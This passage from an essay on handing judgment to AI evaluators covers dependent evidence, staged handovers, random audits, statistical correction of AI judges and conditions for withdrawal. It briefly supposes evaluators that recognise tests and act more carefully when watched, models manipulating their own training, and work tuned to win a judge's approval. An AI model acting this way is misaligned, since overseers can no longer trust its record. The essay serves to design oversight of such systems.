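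Showing that a process changes is also easier than showing that it stays the same. If removing the representation had lowered grades by 3.0 points on settled essays and by 0.4 on contested ones, the board would have good reason to think that the grader decides contested essays differently. The grader's record on settled essays would then be poor evidence for handing over the contested ones, and the board would have learned this without any reference grades.

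## How should the evidence be combined, and what should reverse a handover?

Suppose a safety team thinks there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI evaluator is good enough to judge whether experiments show that a model isn't scheming. The team then gets three favourable results: the evaluator does well on old cases with hidden answers, it agrees with a panel of experts, and attackers fail to get bad work past it. Suppose each result is five times as likely if the evaluator is good enough as if it isn't. If the results are independent, the team multiplies the odds by 5 three times, which gives 125 to 4, or about 97% confidence.

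But all three results may rest on the assumption that the evaluator couldn't detect it was being tested. If it could, it may have judged more carefully during the tests and passed all three regardless of how it judges ordinary cases. In the extreme case, passing one test guarantees passing the other two, so those two add no evidence. The team should then multiply the odds by 5 only once, which gives 5 to 4, or about 56%.

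Real evidence usually falls between these extremes. Suppose a good evaluator always passes. A bad one passes each test one time in five, except that with probability q it recognises the tests and passes them all. Three passes then multiply the odds by

1 / (q + (1 − q) × 0.2³).

If q is 10%, the odds rise by a factor of 9.3 and the team's confidence reaches 70%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the factor can never exceed 1/q, which is 10 here. (Adding similar judges to a panel has a similar limit.) If the team showed that q was 1%, the three results it already has would justify 93% confidence. So checking a shared assumption can raise confidence more than any number of further tests that depend on it.

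### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think that overlooking such dependence could ruin a safety assessment even if every piece of research in it is correct. In their example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together, the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the persona selection model, a proposed explanation of why AI assistants behave like humans. If that explanation is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

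They describe three sources of dependence. AI agents share weights, training data and the biases of the reward models that trained them; human reviewers share biases with one another; and research projects share methods and concepts. Some of this is easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but a group of papers can also be dependent when no two of them appear related. For example, any two of three results might look unrelated even though the third always follows from the other two.

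The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learnt to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time. An assessment based on a few key papers would be easier to check, but people would have to trust whoever chose them.

An organisation can at least write down what would make each finding misleading, then look for reasons that recur. Its next test should be one that would mislead for a different reason. If experts supplied the reference verdicts for most of the findings, a record scored by software or against later events adds more than another expert panel.

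### Mapping the dependence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from the study of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of claims joined by arrows. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the claims that point to it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a simple example of a shared cause of failure, which the diagram should show. If a car's steering fails, its brakes are supposed to bring it to a safe stop. But a slippery road can make both fail, so the network has to include it as a cause of both failures.

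*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) explains one way to do the calculation. The user assigns a degree of belief to each piece of evidence and decides whether a claim needs all of its supports or just one. The user also sets how much each support matters and how much doubt would remain if they all held. The network then uses these inputs to calculate a degree of belief in the main claim.

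Ignoring dependence can make the result too high or too low. Suppose two safeguards each work with 90% probability and either one is enough. The probability that at least one works is 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together. If both have to work, the probabilities are 81% and 90% respectively, so ignoring dependence would make the result too low.

Even methods designed for safety cases can overlook dependence between claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument that a company would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claims about monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting down the model may all depend on the same budget and staff. Bowkis and colleagues cite the safety-case method Assurance 2.0 for its use of belief networks, but its simplified probabilities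 don't include such links. A full network could include them only if somebody had thought of them, and its probabilities would still be people's opinions.

### Who should weigh the evidence?

Weighing evidence is also a judgment that people could hand over. Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to assemble safety assessments in the early stages of automation. Later, AI agents would increasingly do this work, and humans would act more like a funding body looking at the results of a grant.

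An evaluator that weighs the evidence about itself could repeat the mistake that made the evidence misleading. Using a different AI helps only to the extent that its errors differ. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt nevertheless expects that the first AIs people defer to will help decide whether to build and trust more capable ones. He hopes that AIs which start out good enough will improve their successors' alignment and wisdom, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He also warns that people, and even the AIs themselves, may find it difficult to evaluate whether the AIs are good enough at this work.

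Part of this skill can be tested. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI agents sets of related events with known outcomes and checking whether they combine the probabilities correctly. An AI could also search a body of research for shared assumptions, since people can check each one it finds. People who don't benefit from the handover should decide how much those assumptions should reduce confidence in it.

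### Three stages

However well an organisation weighs its evidence, most of it will come from tests rather than ordinary use. A staged handover lets it collect more evidence before much depends on the answer:

1. The AI judges the same cases as people do, but its verdicts have no effect and the human judges don't see them.
2. The AI's verdict comes first, and a person reviews every case.
3. The AI's verdict takes effect, and people judge a random sample of cases from scratch.

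The parallel stage gives the best evidence of accuracy because the human verdicts are independent. In the second stage, people may agree with the AI because they have seen its answer, as the annotators who checked the Universal Verifier did. That stage is more useful for finding out whether reviewers understand the AI's verdicts and are willing to overrule them.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a similar sequence at a web-hosting company in 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) An AI model labelled each change as high or low risk. At first the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until it judged the labels accurate enough. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. Finally, the company let low-risk changes merge without human review but still required it for high-risk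 ones. So the company handed over the fairly narrow judgment of whether a change needed a human reviewer.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people still reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the comparison couldn't have revealed a small one. Even if the changes that skipped review had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671. Engineers could also request review, so the changes that skipped it may have been safer already. Revert counts also leave out problems that nobody noticed.

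Human review was not very thorough before the experiment, with more than half of approvals given without a comment. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the AI had labelled high-risk and a person had then approved.

Other companies report similar results. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports 500 AI-approved changes without a production incident, which is compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.6%. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of changes are approved without a human reviewer and that downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. But Intercom was also trying to double its developers' productivity, so the AI reviewer may not be the reason for the drop.

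*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a much larger system, which has reviewed and merged hundreds of thousands of changes. Engineers reverted these a third as often as other changes, as expected, since the system leaves riskier changes to people. More usefully, Meta widened the handover gradually, relaxing the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, and found no loss of safety. These are all companies' accounts of their own systems, and Vercel sells the agent it describes.

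### Why audits must be random

Reverts and complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices. Random audits can find others. If an evaluator is wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance that 600 randomly chosen verdicts include at least one error is

1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%.

The auditors also have to recognise the error. If they recognise only half of all errors, the chance of catching one falls to 78%.

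Auditing only the cases that the evaluator was unsure about can miss most of its errors, even though errors are more common in those cases. Suppose an evaluator gives 100,000 verdicts. It is unsure about 5,000, of which 100 are wrong, and sure about 95,000, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewing every unsure case would find 100 errors and miss the other 400. The reviewers also could not tell whether the remaining cases contained 400 errors or 4,000.

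An organisation can still examine unsure cases more closely, provided it also audits a random sample of the sure ones and weights each group's error rate by its share of all verdicts. In this example, the error rate is 2% for unsure cases and about 0.42% for sure ones, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.42%, or about 0.5%.

The organisation should choose the audit sample after the evaluator has given its verdicts, so that nobody can take extra care over the cases that auditors will see. Audits measure errors but prevent few of them. If people audit 600 of the 100,000 verdicts, they will find about three errors, while nearly 500 others take effect.

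### Correcting an average with a few human verdicts

A random sample of human verdicts can also correct the overall results. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula:

corrected average = average AI verdict − average of (AI verdict − human verdict) on the sample.

Suppose an AI grader passes 70% of 10,000 bar-exam essays. Examiners grade another 400, chosen at random from the same exam, and pass 65% of them. The AI grader passes 71% of those 400, which is six points too high. Subtracting six points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 64%.

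The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often the grader and the examiners disagree. Suppose the grader passed 32 essays that the examiners failed, and failed eight that they passed. The 95% margin of error for the corrected rate is then about 3.2 points. The examiners' 400 grades alone would give 65% with a margin of 4.7 points. The grader's uncorrected 70% is wrong, despite its margin of only 0.9 points. With the correction, the 400 human grades give about the same precision as 870 would without the AI.

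The reduction in human labels is often smaller. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can more than halve the number of human labels needed. This limit is likely to apply when the model under test is among the most capable.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows what can happen when AI scores are not corrected against human ones. Six AI judges scored 860 real student essays on four topics. On the human-graded sample, their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. A standard statistical test on the AI scores found that quality differed between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant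 difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. A correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31, which removed the false finding.

The correction works only if people label a random sample of cases, a condition that Arawjo calls "not optional". Developers also mustn't use those cases to adjust the evaluator. Even then, the method corrects only the average, not individual verdicts. The exam board would learn that its grader passes too many candidates, but not which ones. It would also be correcting towards the examiners' verdicts, including any mistakes they share.

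### When a record expires

Arawjo asks researchers to report an AI judge's exact model version, prompt and configuration. An organisation needs the same details to know when its evidence no longer applies.

A new model version is the clearest reason to reconsider a handover, since even the Universal Verifier approved more failures when it ran on a newer model. At the company Ona, whose AI agent began approving code changes in March 2026, Stark says that swapping the model counts as a material change to the review policy. Changes to the criteria or the agent's prompt need approval from a named executive. A new version also needs new tests, in addition to an approval that makes somebody responsible.

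Those tests can build on earlier ones. Suppose the old and new versions judge the same 10,000 code changes and disagree on 200. If the only verdicts are approve and reject, the versions are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 9,800, so people need to judge only the 200 to find out which version makes fewer errors. They won't learn how many errors the versions share, so random audits have to continue.

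Small changes to a judge's prompt can matter as much as a new model. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only how many of the examples in the judge's prompt had the verdict "yes". A prompt with mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. A prompt with mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. The experiment used only one judge, and a single model wrote all the answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

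A record can also become outdated when the mix of cases changes, even if the evaluator stays the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge's average can be too high on one mix and too low on another. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If half the work is good, it approves 55%, which is five points too high. If 90% of the work is good, it approves 83%, which is seven points too low. An organisation that kept subtracting five points after the work improved would make the error worse.

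Finally, an evaluator's past record stops counting as evidence when somebody starts training models or selecting work to win its approval. A company that buys its coding agent from one supplier and its AI reviewer from another may not know when this begins, so it should test the reviewer again if the approval rate rises without explanation.

### Conditions for taking the judgment back

An organisation should decide what would reverse a handover before making it, because the savings will be hard to give up later. Vercel set three conditions for ending its experiment: a revert rate above 5.1%, more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or negative feeling in the team. The revert limit was three times the usual rate for the whole repository. But engineers reverted only 0.39% of reviewed low-risk changes, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted 13 times as often without reaching the limit. Vercel also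 mentions a safety threshold of 1%, which is a much better limit for those changes.

A limit based on random audits has to allow for chance. Suppose an organisation audits 600 verdicts a month and accepts an error rate of 0.5%, or three errors in an average month. If it withdraws the evaluator whenever auditors find seven or more errors, an evaluator at the accepted rate has about a 3% chance of reaching that limit in any month, and one at three times that rate has about a 79% chance. Over a year, the evaluator at the accepted rate has about a one-in-three chance of reaching the limit at least once, so withdrawal should mean going back a stage while people investigate, rather than abandoning the evaluator for good.

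The organisation can fix other conditions in advance too. It could withdraw the evaluator if:

- auditors confirm even one error of a kind it has declared intolerable, such as approving code that exposes customers' passwords;
- the error rate for any important group of cases exceeds that group's own limit;
- the model, instructions or mix of cases changes, or somebody starts optimising work for approval, and nobody has repeated the tests;
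- the evaluator turns out to judge differently when it recognises a test;
- new research undermines an assumption that several of the original findings share;
- the audits stop, or too few people remain who can do them.

The last condition is easy to neglect. An exam board that has dismissed its examiners can't take grading back at short notice, even if its rules require it. A board has to keep enough examiners in practice to do the audits and to take over if the AI fails. Someone who doesn't depend on the savings should also have the authority to order the AI's withdrawal.

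### Where staging fails

A staged handover works only if a person or an outcome can reveal the evaluator's errors. If auditors can't recognise any of them, increasing the number of audits from 600 to six million won't help. This is a serious possibility on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where the auditors' own judgment is systematically flawed. Running the AI in parallel with experts has the same weakness, because nobody can tell which is right when they disagree.

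Outcomes can replace expert auditors if they arrive soon enough. An organisation that moves to the next stage after a month will have no evidence about code changes that take a year to cause trouble. Each stage should therefore last longer than errors usually take to appear.

No stage of a handover is long enough if the first visible error is a catastrophe, as it could be when a company wrongly judges a new model safe. Release decisions are also rare, so a company that releases ten models a year would need 60 years to collect 600 safety verdicts.

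The company could still let an AI evaluator stop a release but not authorise one. A mistaken stop delays the release, but people can reverse it after looking at the evaluator's reasons. They would gradually learn how often it stops models without good cause, but much less about how often it would approve a dangerous one, so its record of stops wouldn't justify letting it approve releases.
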